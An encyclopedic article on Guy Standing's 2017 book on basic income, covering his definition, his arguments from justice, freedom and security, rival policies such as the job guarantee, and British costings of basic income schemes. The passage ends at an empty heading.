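# Guy Standing's "Basic Income: And How We Can Make It Happen" (2017)

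## What the book proposes and the economy it describes

A basic income is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. Writers often trace the idea to Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, but it had little organised support until 1986, when a group of economists, philosophers and social scientists founded the network now called the Basic Income Earth Network, or BIEN. One of the founders was Guy Standing, a British labour economist. According to his publisher's biography, Penguin Random House's *Guy Standing*, he was a programme director at the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour matters, and has held professorships at Bath, London and Monash. He is now a professorial research associate at SOAS University of London. Standing had worked for the cause for thirty years when Pelican, an imprint for general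 readers, published his *Basic Income: And How We Can Make It Happen* in May 2017. The book introduces the idea and argues for it at length.

### The definition and its rivals

Standing defines basic income narrowly, as a "modest amount of money paid unconditionally to individuals on a regular basis" (quoted in Christine Sweeney's review for the London School of Economics).

"Modest" means enough to help with basic needs such as food and shelter, though most people would still want paid work on top. Critics on the left like this part least. In his *Review* for E-International Relations, Harry Shutt points out that the British schemes Standing accepts would pay well under £100 a week, when the usual poverty line (60% of median income) was well over £200. "Regular" means weekly or monthly, so people can budget. The payment comes in cash, so recipients choose what to buy. It goes to individuals,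 at the same rate for married and single people, so officials have no reason to ask who lives with whom. In *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Standing (2025) adds a smaller amount for each child, which the state would normally pay to the mother.

The most important feature of the payment is that it is unconditional. Recipients would not have to look for work or have a record of past contributions. There would also be no means test, the official check on income or savings that decides whether someone gets a benefit and how much. The payment would therefore stay the same when earnings rise, although people would pay tax on those earnings in the usual way. The only requirement would be legal residence.

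The closest alternative to a basic income is a negative income tax, under which the state pays people below an income threshold and reduces the payment as their income rises. In theory, the two can leave people with the same income. Suppose the state pays everyone £80 a week and taxes all earnings at 30%. Someone earning £100 keeps £70 of it and has £150 in total. Under a negative income tax with the same £80 floor, withdrawn at 30%, that person gets £50 from the state, pays no tax and also has £150. With a floor *G*, a rate *t* and earnings *y*, both systems leave a person with *y* + *G* − *ty*.

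Unlike a basic income, a negative income tax requires the state to find out what a person earned before it pays them. If it settles payments once a year, the money can arrive long after a month of low earnings. In its review of the book, the Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a British charity that favours basic income, says it thinks Standing makes too much of this delay, since employers could do the calculation weekly or monthly. It sees the extra administration as the real drawback.

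A minimum income guarantee tops people up to a fixed level, so with an £80 floor someone earning £50 receives £30. If she earns £10 more, her top-up falls to £20 and her total income stays at £80. A capital grant isn't reduced when someone earns more, but it is paid only once, typically at the start of adult life. Standing worries that an eighteen-year-old can lose a lump sum through one bad decision. Monthly payments reduce that risk because next year's money can't be wasted in advance.

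Standing does not want a basic income to replace the welfare state. Standing (2019), in *Piloting Basic Income as Common Dividends*, a report for the Labour Party's shadow chancellor, states that nothing in the concept requires a government to pay a basic income instead of any other policy. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust likewise reads the book's economic argument in chapter 5 as a case for schemes that keep means-tested benefits and recalculate them to take the basic income into account. But Standing condemns means-testing at length, and a payment as small as the ones he discusses would leave many people still subject to it. Shutt's E-International Relations review stresses this problem and complains that Standing is vague about how the mixture would work.

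Standing also compares his proposal with policies governments already use. In chapter 9 he scores minimum wages, means-tested benefits, social insurance, subsidised food, workfare (benefits in return for compulsory work) and tax credits against five principles of social justice, and none meets more than two. This result is less surprising than it looks because the principles are his own. Some of these policies are also hardly alternatives to a basic income. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust notes that a minimum wage and social insurance could both exist alongside a basic income, and might work better with one.

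### Wages, rentiers and the precariat

Standing wants the payment mainly because he thinks the twentieth-century way of distributing income has broken down for good. Under that system, pay rose roughly with productivity, the value of what an hour's work produces, and most households got their share of growth through wages. In the World Economic Forum's *The precariat, populism and robots*, a short version of the argument that he wrote a few months before the book came out, Standing claims that real wages in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had stagnated for more than three decades. That is too sweeping, since British pay, for example, grew fairly steadily until the financial crisis of 2008. The weaker claim that typical pay fell behind productivity in a number of rich countries is easier to defend, and it is enough for his argument.

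The gains went, he argues, to rentiers: people and companies whose income comes from owning property, whether physical, financial or intellectual. He has in mind patents and copyrights that grant a monopoly over an idea, often one that grew out of publicly funded research. He also counts the digital platforms that match workers with customers and keep 20 to 30% of each transaction. Governments made matters worse, in his telling, by subsidising the owners while cutting benefits for everyone else. (His proposal to pay for a basic income out of these rents comes up later.)

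Work meanwhile became less secure. Standing uses the term "precariat" for the growing class of people with insecure jobs, volatile pay and shrinking entitlements. He thinks income statistics understate their hardship because these people have lost the benefits that used to come with a job, spend part of their earnings on debt repayments, and do a good deal of unpaid work.

The older welfare state does little for them. Social insurance of the kind William Beveridge designed for Britain in the 1940s assumes long spells of steady employment, during which workers and employers pay contributions that later entitle the worker to benefits. Someone who moves between short contracts may never contribute enough to qualify. Governments have therefore relied increasingly on means-tested benefits, and Standing describes two traps that these benefits create.

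Economists call the first the poverty trap. A person on benefits gains little from earning more because the state withdraws the benefit as pay rises. Standing says people moving into low-paid jobs face an effective marginal tax rate (the share of an extra pound lost to tax and withdrawn benefits) of 80% or more. At 80%, a claimant who earns another £10 keeps £2. He adds, with some justice, that the salariat, his word for employees with secure salaries, would protest in the streets over rates like that.

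Standing's own addition is the precarity trap, which arises from the wait for benefits to restart. Suppose a claimant on £90 a week takes a two-week job that leaves her £40 a week better off, a gain of £80. When the job ends, she must claim again. If she then goes two weeks without benefits and the missed payments are never backdated, she loses £180, which leaves her £100 worse off than if she had turned the job down. A basic income removes this risk for the part of her income that it covers, because it continues while she works.

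Standing's last step is to argue that people in this position grow angry and vote for populists. He calls basic income a "political imperative" because he expects support for demagogues to keep growing without something like it. This is the hardest link to check, because people vote for populists for many reasons besides insecurity. The two traps, by contrast, follow from the benefit rules, and anyone can work them out from a claimant's payslip.

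### What Standing says about automation

Standing treats technology as one more source of pressure. In chapter 5 he doubts the forecasts of a jobless future but expects inequality to keep rising. The World Economic Forum article explains his reasoning in more detail. He calls the evidence for imminent mass unemployment "mixed", but considers it clear that new technology makes it easier for companies to redesign jobs and move them elsewhere, and that it sends more income to the owners of the machines. For example, software that lets a firm split a steady job into short tasks changes the worker's position without changing the number of jobs.

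He still thinks that governments should prepare for worse. In chapter 12 he lists "strategic preparedness" for technological disruption among the reasons for a basic income, alongside justice, freedom and security. The phrase implies that large-scale displacement is possible, but not when it will come or how likely it is. A year after the book, Standing wrote in *The Economist*, in *UBI improves lives, enhances freedom and is a matter of social justice*, that the case for a basic income does not rest on robots and artificial intelligence causing mass unemployment.

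Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of OpenAI, announced in January 2016 that he wanted to fund a study of basic income. He expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating great wealth, and thought some national version of the payment would follow. His case for basic income depends mostly on that forecast, while Standing's uses it as one argument among several. The study became a cash trial in Texas and Illinois. *From innovation to inequality* (White, 2025) describes it as a prime example of AI leaders backing the policy while their products threaten millions of jobs.

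In 2017 there were good grounds for doubting the forecasts. The best-known forecast, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. According to Shackleton's *Robocalypse Now?* (2018), they asked a workshop of machine-learning experts whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, identified the job features (manual dexterity, for example) associated with the experts' "no" answers, and used those features to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. A team at the OECD objected that people with the same job title do quite different tasks. Using the tasks that individual workers reported, the team put the share at high risk at 9% in the United States and 10% in Britain.

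Both figures describe what machines could do, not what employers will do. Shackleton, an economist at the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs and an opponent of basic income, added that to replace a worker, a machine must also be cheaper and acceptable to regulators, and that falling prices free up spending that creates jobs elsewhere. His view of the jobless future was therefore fairly close to Standing's. Shutt, in the E-International Relations review, instead accused Standing of failing to grasp how fast technology was about to transform the economy.

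### Jobs and AI since the book

AI systems have since improved far beyond anything discussed in that debate, though the figures on jobs have changed more slowly. Some of the barriers Shackleton listed, such as the need to improvise when data are scarce, look much weaker in 2026 than they did in 2018.

Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 87,000 American job cuts attributed to AI between January and May 2026. That is roughly one job in 1,800 in a country with around 160 million employees. The count is also imprecise. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it omits firms that quietly stop hiring.

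Andrea Nahles, head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*. About 46 million people work in Germany, so the loss would be under 2% of jobs. But the new jobs may not suit the people who lost the old ones, and banking, insurance and business services face the most upheaval.

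So far this looks more like the disruption Standing described than the jobless future he doubted, but five months of layoffs and one official's forecast cannot settle what much more capable systems will do over the next decade. They also have little bearing on his main claim about technology, which concerns insecurity and the division of income. To test that claim, one would want to know whether workers in exposed occupations are getting shorter contracts or more erratic pay, and whether owners are getting a larger share of income. Standing distrusts the usual statistics, and in October 2026 he published a piece on the London School of Economics' blogs titled "Official statistics conceal labour market inequalities and the plight of the precariat".

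Standing has said more about AI over the years, but he does not seem to have made it central to his argument. In a 2020 interview, *Mitja Stefancic interviews Guy Standing*, he named robots as one of eight modern "giants" that a basic income would help to fight, in a list that also includes inequality, insecurity, debt and populism. That autumn he joined a panel in Seoul on whether AI would create new social classes. The published summary of his 2025 Gresham lecture bases the economic case on rentiers, the precariat and chronic uncertainty, and does not mention AI. He did discuss AI in a podcast that Knight (2026) announced on BIEN's website. His own list of *Recent Publications* includes a November 2026 article for *The Humanist Review of AI*, whose title, "Basic income as a right to shared wealth", refers to ownership and not to AI.

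Altman has moved towards that position. Weeks, who writes a newsletter on the subject, quotes him in 2026: "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." He now prefers to give citizens a collective stake in computing power or company shares. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports the same shift and quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who explicitly makes his support for long-term income payments conditional on AI permanently reducing the demand for labour.

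People who expect heavy job losses can still prefer another policy to a basic income. A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares twenty-four policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy almost without human labour, and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax. The comparison relied on an automated evaluation method, so the ranking is only as good as the criteria used. But it shows that a negative income tax, long a rival to basic income, is still a serious alternative.

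Most of Standing's case would hold even if AI destroyed no jobs on balance. Only the argument from preparedness depends on mass job loss being a real possibility. The claim to a share of inherited wealth (his "social dividend") does not depend on the unemployment rate, and neither does the argument from freedom. His diagnosis depends on wages lagging and work being insecure, which can happen at full employment. He held much of it in 1986, when his worry was the push for flexible labour markets under Margaret Thatcher, as he recalls in Tazzioli and Standing's *From forced labour to creative work*.

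Parts of Standing's case for a basic income would be weaker if jobs disappeared. Removing the poverty and precarity traps helps people only where there is low-paid work for them to take. Standing also designed the payment, well under £100 a week, as a floor under other income, but for someone with no prospect of a wage it would be most of what they had.

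## The argument from justice, freedom and security

Standing puts the moral case for a basic income ahead of the economic one. In the 2019 openDemocracy article *Basic income and the three varieties of freedom*, he calls the main arguments ethical and says they are not about poverty as such. A critic who shows that some other benefit reduces poverty more cheaply has therefore not refuted him. His three justifications are justice, freedom and security, in that order. Together they have to support a payment that is universal, unconditional and regular, but none supports all three features equally well.

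### A share of inherited wealth

Chapter 2 starts from the claim that most of anyone's wealth comes from what earlier generations built and discovered, and from natural resources that nobody made. Standing adds in a 2021 New Statesman article that we can't work out whose ancestors contributed what, so nobody has a better claim to this inheritance than anyone else. He argues that since societies already let a minority inherit private fortunes they did nothing to earn, everyone should inherit a share of the collective fortune, paid out through a basic income as a social dividend.

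The first premise is the easiest to accept. A programmer in Oslo earns more than an equally able one in Lagos largely because of the firms, schools and courts around her. In *UBI and Flat Tax*, the Nobel-winning economist Herbert Simon also attributed differences in income largely to "social capital", meaning knowledge and membership of families and other privileged networks. But he pointed out that whether people may keep what they inherit in this way is a question of value, not of fact.

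Standing's favourite intellectual ancestor is Thomas Paine, the English-born radical of the American and French revolutions. In *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96, Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers deserved to keep the value they added by cultivating it, but nobody could separate that value from the land itself. Private owners therefore ended up with both, and each owed the community a ground-rent. Paine proposed to collect this rent when property passed to heirs. He put England's total property at £1,300 million and assumed that a thirtieth of it was inherited each year. The state would take a tenth of what went to sons and daughters and, on average, a fifth of the rest. This would raise about £5.7 million a year, enough to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50.

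Paine supports Standing on universality. He wanted both rich and poor to receive the money, to prevent "invidious distinctions", and he insisted that it was a right and not charity. He gives much less support to a monthly income for people of working age, since a labourer of thirty would have received nothing until he was fifty. Most of the money would still have been paid as regular income, because by Paine's figures the yearly pensions would take £4 million and the lump sums only £1.35 million.

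The choice between a lump sum and a regular income needs a separate argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading academic defender of basic income, prefers regular payments on paternalistic grounds. Standing's worry that eighteen-year-olds would waste a grant is also paternalistic, which is slightly awkward because he condemns paternalism. However, a rule that protects everybody from their own bad decisions is easier to defend than one that singles out the poor.

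The premises also do not determine the size or form of the payment. A share of common wealth is worth whatever that wealth yields, which may have little to do with the price of food and rent. A government could deliver the share in a form other than cash, such as free health care or transport.

Standing also draws on experiments that the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report in *Choosing Justice*. They asked groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland to agree on a rule for distributing income before any of them knew what their own share would be. The design imitates a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in this position would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Only one of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose this rule. Ten chose to maximise average income, and about 78% chose to maximise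 it while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. In North America the minimum averaged slightly more than $10,000 a year, which was the poverty line in the experiment's imaginary societies.

This is decent evidence that people who don't know their own prospects want a guaranteed minimum income, at least when they are students playing for small sums. But we can learn little from it about a basic income. Some groups went on to earn money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the experimenters taxed those who earned more than the floor to top up those who earned less. This is a minimum income guarantee, which Standing rejects. Several students also worried that a high floor would leave people with too little reason to work, and one wanted to help only those who could not look after themselves.

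### Freedom and the power to refuse

Some on the free-market right support basic income, and chapter 3 contrasts their idea of freedom with Standing's. Libertarians consider a person free when others, above all the state, leave her alone. *The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income* quotes the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who prefers cash to benefits in kind for this reason. Cash lets recipients choose, while food vouchers imply that the state does not trust them.

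The American political scientist Charles Murray goes much further. According to Clifford and Dunk's *Universal Basic Income*, a critique from the socialist left, he would pay every adult $10,000 a year and abolish the rest of the welfare state, including public pensions and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Neves and Merrill describe a related motive among classical liberals, who find it easier to justify scrapping market regulations such as the minimum wage once an income floor is in place.

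Standing wants the same unconditional cash but thinks this idea of freedom leaves something out. He prefers republican freedom, which the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive. On this view, you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. Standing's example is a wife who needs her husband's permission. Even if he is kind and always agrees, she is unfree because he could change his mind. Friedrich Hayek, a hero of the free-market right, also thought that freedom meant not being subject to another person's will, according to the Niskanen Center's *Hayek, republican freedom, and the minimum income*.

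Republican freedom gives Standing a better argument against conditions than justice does. An official who can stop a claimant's money has the kind of power republicans object to, even if she never uses it. In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?*, Pettit (2007) also argues for paying everyone because, if only the poor could claim, they would have to do so as "a class apart" that depends on the goodwill of others.

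The argument is weaker against a negative income tax, because a tax office that pays people automatically by a published formula also has little discretion. Noguera (2018) objects more radically that republicanism is consistent with some kind of workfare, so republicans can't condemn workfare on principle without giving up ideas they treat as central. A work requirement that a parliament sets in public, and that claimants can contest in court, restricts people without leaving them at the mercy of any one official.

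Standing calls a basic income necessary but not sufficient for republican freedom. He thinks it necessary because people without secure money have to accept what others offer them. It isn't sufficient because it gives a worker no say over her shifts or how her manager treats her. For that, he writes, people also need "agency or voice", which in practice means organising together. Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, likewise argues that a basic income would not secure republican freedom in the labour market, even if that freedom requires one. Calling it necessary also looks too strong, since savings, a scarce skill or a good union can let a worker refuse what she is offered.

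It is even more doubtful that a modest payment would let anyone refuse a bad job. Standing accepts that a basic income would have to start below subsistence. Clifford and Dunk quote a research paper for a planned pilot in Fife, Scotland, on the possibility that people could choose not to work. They think this is unlikely on the £73.10 a week used in most of the models.

Suppose a worker has £1,000 in savings and spends £250 a week. If she quits her job and has no other income, her savings last four weeks. With a basic income of £70 a week, they last about five and a half. She can wait a little longer for something better, but not indefinitely. *Freedom, exit and basic income* defends the republican case on roughly these terms, by distinguishing between reducing an employer's power and eliminating it. The payment may make more difference at home, since someone whose partner controls the money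 would no longer have to ask for every small thing if she had £70 a week of her own.

### Security against uncertainty

The third justification, in chapter 4, depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. A risk has known odds. If 4% of workers lose their jobs each year and each claim costs £5,000, an insurer can cover everyone for £200 each plus running costs. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, or perhaps even what the event will be. A freelance translator can't insure herself against her whole trade changing, because no insurer could work out what to charge.

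Standing returns to the point in chapter 9, which a Polish journal published in translation as *Alternatywy dla dochodu podstawowego* (2017). Social insurance covers a short list of events, such as illness, accident and unemployment, but the precariat, he argues, mostly suffers from uncertainty. A basic income helps because people receive it before anything goes wrong and never have to show that their misfortune is covered.

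Standing overstates the contrast. Much of the hardship he describes is irregular pay, and he cites an American study in which three-quarters of the lowest-earning fifth saw their monthly income change by 30% or more. Swings this common can be measured, and governments could insure people against them. Standing himself gives more ordinary reasons why governments don't: the contribution rules exclude many insecure workers, and better-off workers resent covering them. Governments could change those rules. Antonucci (2017) complains that Standing dismisses the German and Nordic systems too easily, given that they kept inequality comparatively low.

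A flat payment also has the weakness that, unlike insurance, it does not replace lost wages. Someone who loses a job paying £400 a week gets the same £70 she got the week before. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust makes a similar point about the whole economy, that means-tested benefits rise in a recession and a basic income does not. For this reason, Standing suggests an extra payment that varies with economic conditions. The security argument therefore supports a basic income alongside social insurance much better than one that replaces it.

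### Something for nothing

Many people object that a basic income rewards those who contribute nothing. Van Parijs (2018), in *Basic Income and the Left*, explains why this objection divides the left in particular. Some socialists condemn capitalism because owners take part of the product without working, and they see a basic income as extending that privilege to everybody. Others condemn it because workers have no real choice but to sell their labour, and they see a basic income as a liberation.

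Standing replies that societies already accept something for nothing on a large scale, through private inheritance. This shows only that many critics are inconsistent. A critic could consistently argue that the state should tax inheritance heavily and also not pay people for doing nothing.

His better reply comes from the argument about justice. If the money is a person's own share of common wealth, she owes no work for it, just as a shareholder owes no work for a dividend. Karl Widerquist adds in *Mandatory Participation on Trial* that property owners already impose on everyone else, because people need resources to live and must satisfy the few who own them to get access. On this view, a basic income compensates people for a loss.

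But this covers only money that comes from common wealth. Suppose a nurse pays more tax on her wages so that a healthy neighbour can spend his days surfing. She can still reasonably ask what he does for her. Her complaint applies to schemes funded by adjusting existing taxes and benefits, which the Citizen's Basic Income Trust says a government could easily do. The Trust defends these schemes differently, saying that financial security makes people better able to contribute. Standing would add that much useful work, such as care, goes unpaid. Both points are true of many recipients, but neither answers the nurse's complaint about the surfer.

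Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, fears that the payment would buy off people whose contribution nobody wants any more, leaving them with an income but no respected place in society. Standing thinks that defenders of employment exaggerate what jobs do for people. He argues in chapter 9 that the unemployed are unhappy largely because they are out of work against their will and living on a mean, stigmatising benefit. He also cites Gallup polls in which fewer than a third of American employees felt engaged in their jobs. This is a fair answer for people who choose to leave paid work, but Sandel is worried about people who want to contribute and can't find anyone who wants what they offer. A monthly payment doesn't give them a respected place in society, and a government could treat it as a reason to stop trying to create one.

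Tony Atkinson, a British economist who studied inequality, tried to avoid the reciprocity objection with a "participation income". The state would pay it to everyone who did something socially useful, such as a job, study, care or volunteering. Standing rejects the idea in chapter 8. Officials would have to decide which activities count and then check that people were doing them, which is difficult when someone is looking after a grandmother at home. Well-paid employees would meet the condition just by doing their jobs, while people with no steady job would have to keep proving that they deserved the money.

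The Trust's review says Standing rightly demolishes the proposal, and his point about administration is strong. But Atkinson was looking for something that voters who dislike unconditional payments might accept. Standing's objections give those voters no reason to accept a basic income instead.

### Five principles and the job guarantee

In chapter 9, Standing turns his moral case into a test by scoring nine alternatives to basic income against five principles. One is the job guarantee, under which the state offers a job to anyone who wants one.

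| Principle | A policy is just only if it... | Job guarantee | Basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security difference | improves the security of the least secure groups | Fails | Passes |
| Paternalism test | puts no controls on some groups that the freest groups do not face | Fails | Passes |
| Rights, not charity | extends the rights of recipients and limits the discretion of providers | Fails | Passes |
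| Ecological constraint | imposes no ecological cost on the community or on those directly affected | Not applicable | Passes |
| Dignified work | does not stop people, especially the most insecure, from working in a dignified way | Fails | Passes |

The job guarantee does as badly as workfare. Standing concedes that it could meet the first principle if the state found suitable jobs for everyone, including people with disabilities, but he thinks this unlikely. No state could offer everyone a well-paid job that suited their skills, so in practice people would get jobs like street-cleaning or shelf-stacking. He asks what would happen to those who refused, and objects that the scheme would impose duties that the better-off don't have. He also argues that no government could keep the promise, because market economies need some unemployment to keep inflation stable. He kept attacking the idea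 after the book came out. A 2018 piece in his list of *Articles & Interviews* calls it "a bad joke for the precariat - and for freedom", and his 2019 report for Labour had an appendix against it.

Bill Mitchell, an Australian economist, replied to that appendix in *The Job Guarantee misinformation campaign*. He is a leading proponent of modern monetary theory, which holds that a government issuing its own currency faces no financial limit on its spending. He describes the job guarantee as an unconditional offer of work, with holiday and sick pay, at a wage high enough for people to take a full part in society. People who could not work would have a separate safety net. The scheme would also restrain inflation, as unemployment does now, because the state would keep a reserve of workers in paid jobs and private firms could hire from it.

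Mitchell accuses Standing of ignoring decades of research on these questions and of contradicting himself. Standing praises unpaid care and environmental work by people on a basic income, but when the state proposes to pay them for it, he compares it to the menial tasks courts impose on offenders. Mitchell also argues that reciprocity need not be grim. The state could employ a surfer to surf, for example, if the surfer also taught schoolchildren about water safety.

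Standing is right about the kind of jobs on offer, since Mitchell says openly that they are meant for the least skilled and would not match the training of qualified workers. His charge of paternalism is harder to defend, because it depends on what happens to someone who turns the job down. If she keeps the benefits she would otherwise have had, the guarantee gives her another option without controlling anyone, but if she loses them, it is workfare. Standing expects governments to take those benefits away, yet he does not expect them to use a basic income as an excuse to cut other benefits. Mitchell fairly objects to this double standard.

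Standing's principles favor a basic income, although he did not invent the test for this book. He had been using the first two principles to argue for a basic income for more than a decade. The second and third come close to restating that a payment should be unconditional. On the fourth, he marks all nine alternatives "not applicable" and passes a basic income, although people would spend some of the money in ways that pollute. No principle concerns cost, or whether people who want a job can find one, which is a test the job guarantee would pass and a basic income would fail.

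Standing's scoring favours a basic income even more than his principles do. He judges the rival policies by how governments run them, or how he expects governments to, but judges a basic income by how he would design it. A specific basic income scheme can fail his first principle. Clifford and Dunk cite Scottish government modelling of a plan from the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, that would pay working-age adults £71 a week. More than 10% of households in the poorest tenth would lose money, as would almost half of those in the third-poorest tenth.

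## How a basic income would be paid for and introduced

In chapter 7, Standing answers an arithmetical objection from the British economist John Kay. The average tax rate a country needs is the basic income as a share of average income, plus other public spending as a share of national income. If everybody receives a fifth of average income, the payments add up to a fifth of national income, and taxes must cover them as well as schools, hospitals and the army.

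Suppose income per head is £30,000 and other public spending takes 25% of it. A basic income of £4,500 a year, or £87 a week, is 15% of income per head and brings the required tax rate to 40%. Doubling the payment to £173 a week raises the rate to 55%. Kay concluded that a payment large enough to live on would cost too much, and that an affordable one would be too small. His arithmetic is correct, and it largely explains why the British schemes that people have costed in detail pay well under £100 a week.

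### Gross and net cost

Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times replied that a basic income should be compared with disposable income, the money people have left to spend. In the example, public services take 25% of national income, leaving people with 75%. A basic income worth 30% of average disposable income is then 22.5% of average income, and the tax rate comes to 47.5%. This is a fair point about what counts as generous, but the tax rate falls only because the payment has fallen from £9,000 a year to £6,750.

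Standing adds that governments could cut tax reliefs and subsidies that mainly benefit companies and the well-off. The Royal Society of Arts (RSA) counts on £10 billion a year from ending higher-rate tax relief on pension contributions in *Creative citizen, creative state* (2015). That would give everyone aged 25 to 64 less than £6 a week.

Standing's best reply is that the state would recover much of the payment from better-off recipients through tax. The gross cost of a basic income is everything the state pays out, and the net cost is what remains after subtracting the tax recovered and the savings on other benefits. Standing borrows an example from the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw that compares two policies. One pays everybody $10,000 a year and taxes all income at 20%. The other pays the full $10,000 only to people with no income, reduces it by 20 cents for every dollar earned, and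 taxes income above $50,000 at 20%.

| | Person earning $20,000 | Person earning $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal payment** | | |
| Receives | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pays in tax | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Ends up with | $26,000 | $90,000 |
| **Means-tested payment** | | |
| Receives | $6,000 | $0 |
| Pays in tax | $0 | $10,000 |
| Ends up with | $26,000 | $90,000 |

For these two people, the universal policy has a gross cost of $20,000 and the means-tested one $6,000. Yet under both policies the state collects $4,000 more than it pays out, and each person's final income is the same under either policy. Mankiw (2020), in *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich*, repeats the comparison with a $12,000 payment and a $60,000 threshold, and argues that it refutes many criticisms of basic income.

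A negative income tax is equivalent to a universal basic income only if its payment shrinks slowly as income rises. *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* compares the two policies in a model of the American economy. The best universal payment in the model is 7.2% of average income. A negative income tax that is generous to the very poor and then phases out quickly achieves similar average welfare and costs 2.3% of GDP. But the quick phase-out imposes a high effective marginal tax rate on low earnings, which is the poverty trap that Standing wants to abolish.

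A large basic income is expensive even when measured by net cost. Martin Wolf, also of the Financial Times, later dismissed a British basic income of £11,200 per adult because it would cost £580 billion, about a quarter of GDP. In a review on the Basic Income Earth Network's website, Geoff Crocker calls this argument superficial and cites work by Malcolm Torry and Stewart Lansley on schemes that pay for themselves. However, those schemes pay at most about a third of Wolf's figure, which is equivalent to £215 a week.

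### What the British costings found

The British estimates behind chapter 7 use tax and benefit rates from 2012 to 2016. Most come from microsimulation, in which researchers apply the existing tax and benefit rules, and then those of the new scheme, to a large survey of households and compare the results. The researchers assume that the scheme does not change how much anyone works.

Howard Reed and Stewart Lansley (2016), in *Universal Basic Income: An idea whose time has come?*, tested five schemes for the left-leaning pressure group Compass. The cheapest of their hybrid schemes would pay £61 a week to adults over 25, £51 to younger adults, £49 to children and £41 to pensioners on top of the state pension. Its gross cost would be £176.9 billion. Smaller payments of other benefits would save £36.1 billion and higher taxes would raise £140.2 billion, leaving a net cost of £0.7 billion.

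Most of the £140 billion the scheme needs would come from two changes. It would abolish the personal allowance, the £10,600 a year that people could then earn before paying income tax, and it would charge National Insurance, a second tax on earnings, at 12% on every pound. Income tax rates would also rise by three percentage points. Child poverty would fall by 38%, from 16.4% of children to 10.1%.

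In *An evaluation of a strictly revenue neutral Citizen's Income scheme*, Torry (2016) proposes a payment that closely matches the allowances people would lose. At a tax rate of 20%, the personal allowance was worth £2,120 a year. The National Insurance threshold was worth another £967. Together they come to £59.37 a week, so Torry set the payment for working-age adults at £60. Standing's book gives this figure as £50, which was the amount in an earlier version. Torry corrects the figure in his review of the book for the Citizen's Basic Income Trust and says that Standing had already acknowledged the mistake.

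Most workers would lose tax allowances worth about as much as their basic income, and would also pay higher tax rates. A single employee on £20,000 who claims no benefits would receive £3,120, lose allowances worth £3,087 and pay another £600 because tax rates would rise by three percentage points, leaving her £567 a year worse off. Someone at home with no earnings and a working partner would gain the full £3,120. An unemployed claimant on £73.10 a week would still receive the same amount, but £60 of it would come without conditions.

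Schemes that replace most means-tested benefits are much worse for the poor. Reed and Lansley also modelled one such scheme, which pays £73.10 to adults under pension age and sets the basic rate of income tax at 30%. It costs £43 billion net and raises child poverty by 10.4 percentage points, to more than a quarter of all children. The flat payment for a child is too small to make up for lost tax credits, and some disabled claimants lose their extra payments. Abolishing the personal allowance as well turns the cost into a large saving, but then 23% of the poorest tenth lose more than a fifth of their income.

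The RSA's plan would also replace most benefits. It would pay £71 a week to people aged 25 to 64. To protect poor families, it would pay more for children under five than the standard child rate. The RSA puts the net cost at between £9.8 billion and £16.4 billion, and notes that three tax cuts in force in 2015–16 had cost £19.5 billion. It also suggests that people aged 18 to 25 might have to sign a public promise to contribute, which nobody would enforce but which means the plan isn't quite unconditional.

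| Scheme | Weekly payment to most working-age adults | Means-tested benefits | Net cost a year | Poor households losing more than 5% of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torry | £60 | Kept and recalculated | Saves £2.8bn | 3.2% of the poorest fifth |
| Reed and Lansley, smaller hybrid | £61 | Kept and recalculated | £0.7bn | 1.9% of the poorest tenth |
| Reed and Lansley, larger hybrid | £71 | Kept and recalculated | £8.2bn | 1.6% of the poorest tenth |
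| RSA | £71 | Mostly replaced | £9.8bn to £16.4bn | Not estimated |
| Reed and Lansley, full replacement | £73.10 | Mostly replaced | £43bn | 29.2% of the poorest tenth |

Torry complains that Standing says the RSA's plan would limit losses among the poor, although the RSA had not done the microsimulation needed to count those losses. The Scottish government's later modelling of the plan supports Torry's criticism.

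The difference between a small cost and a small saving deserves little weight, because estimates can vary widely between models. Reed and Lansley's model showed Torry's earlier £50 scheme saving £29 billion, while Torry's own model had shown a saving of £1.9 billion. They traced nearly all of the gap to Torry's model using older tax allowances and not correcting for the kinds of household that the survey under-represents. His 2016 paper fixes both problems. The finding that full replacement hurts many poor households is much more reliable, because full replacement substitutes a payment that does not vary with need for payments that do.

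Later schemes stay in the same range. Lansley and Reed's 2019 update, which the Big Issue reported, would pay £60 a week to adults under 65, £40 for each child and £175 to older people, and would cost £28 billion. It would replace child benefit and the state pension but keep means-tested benefits. A later scheme from the Citizen's Income Trust would pay £65 to adults aged 25 to 64 and still limit the rise in income tax to three percentage points.

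### The means tests that remain

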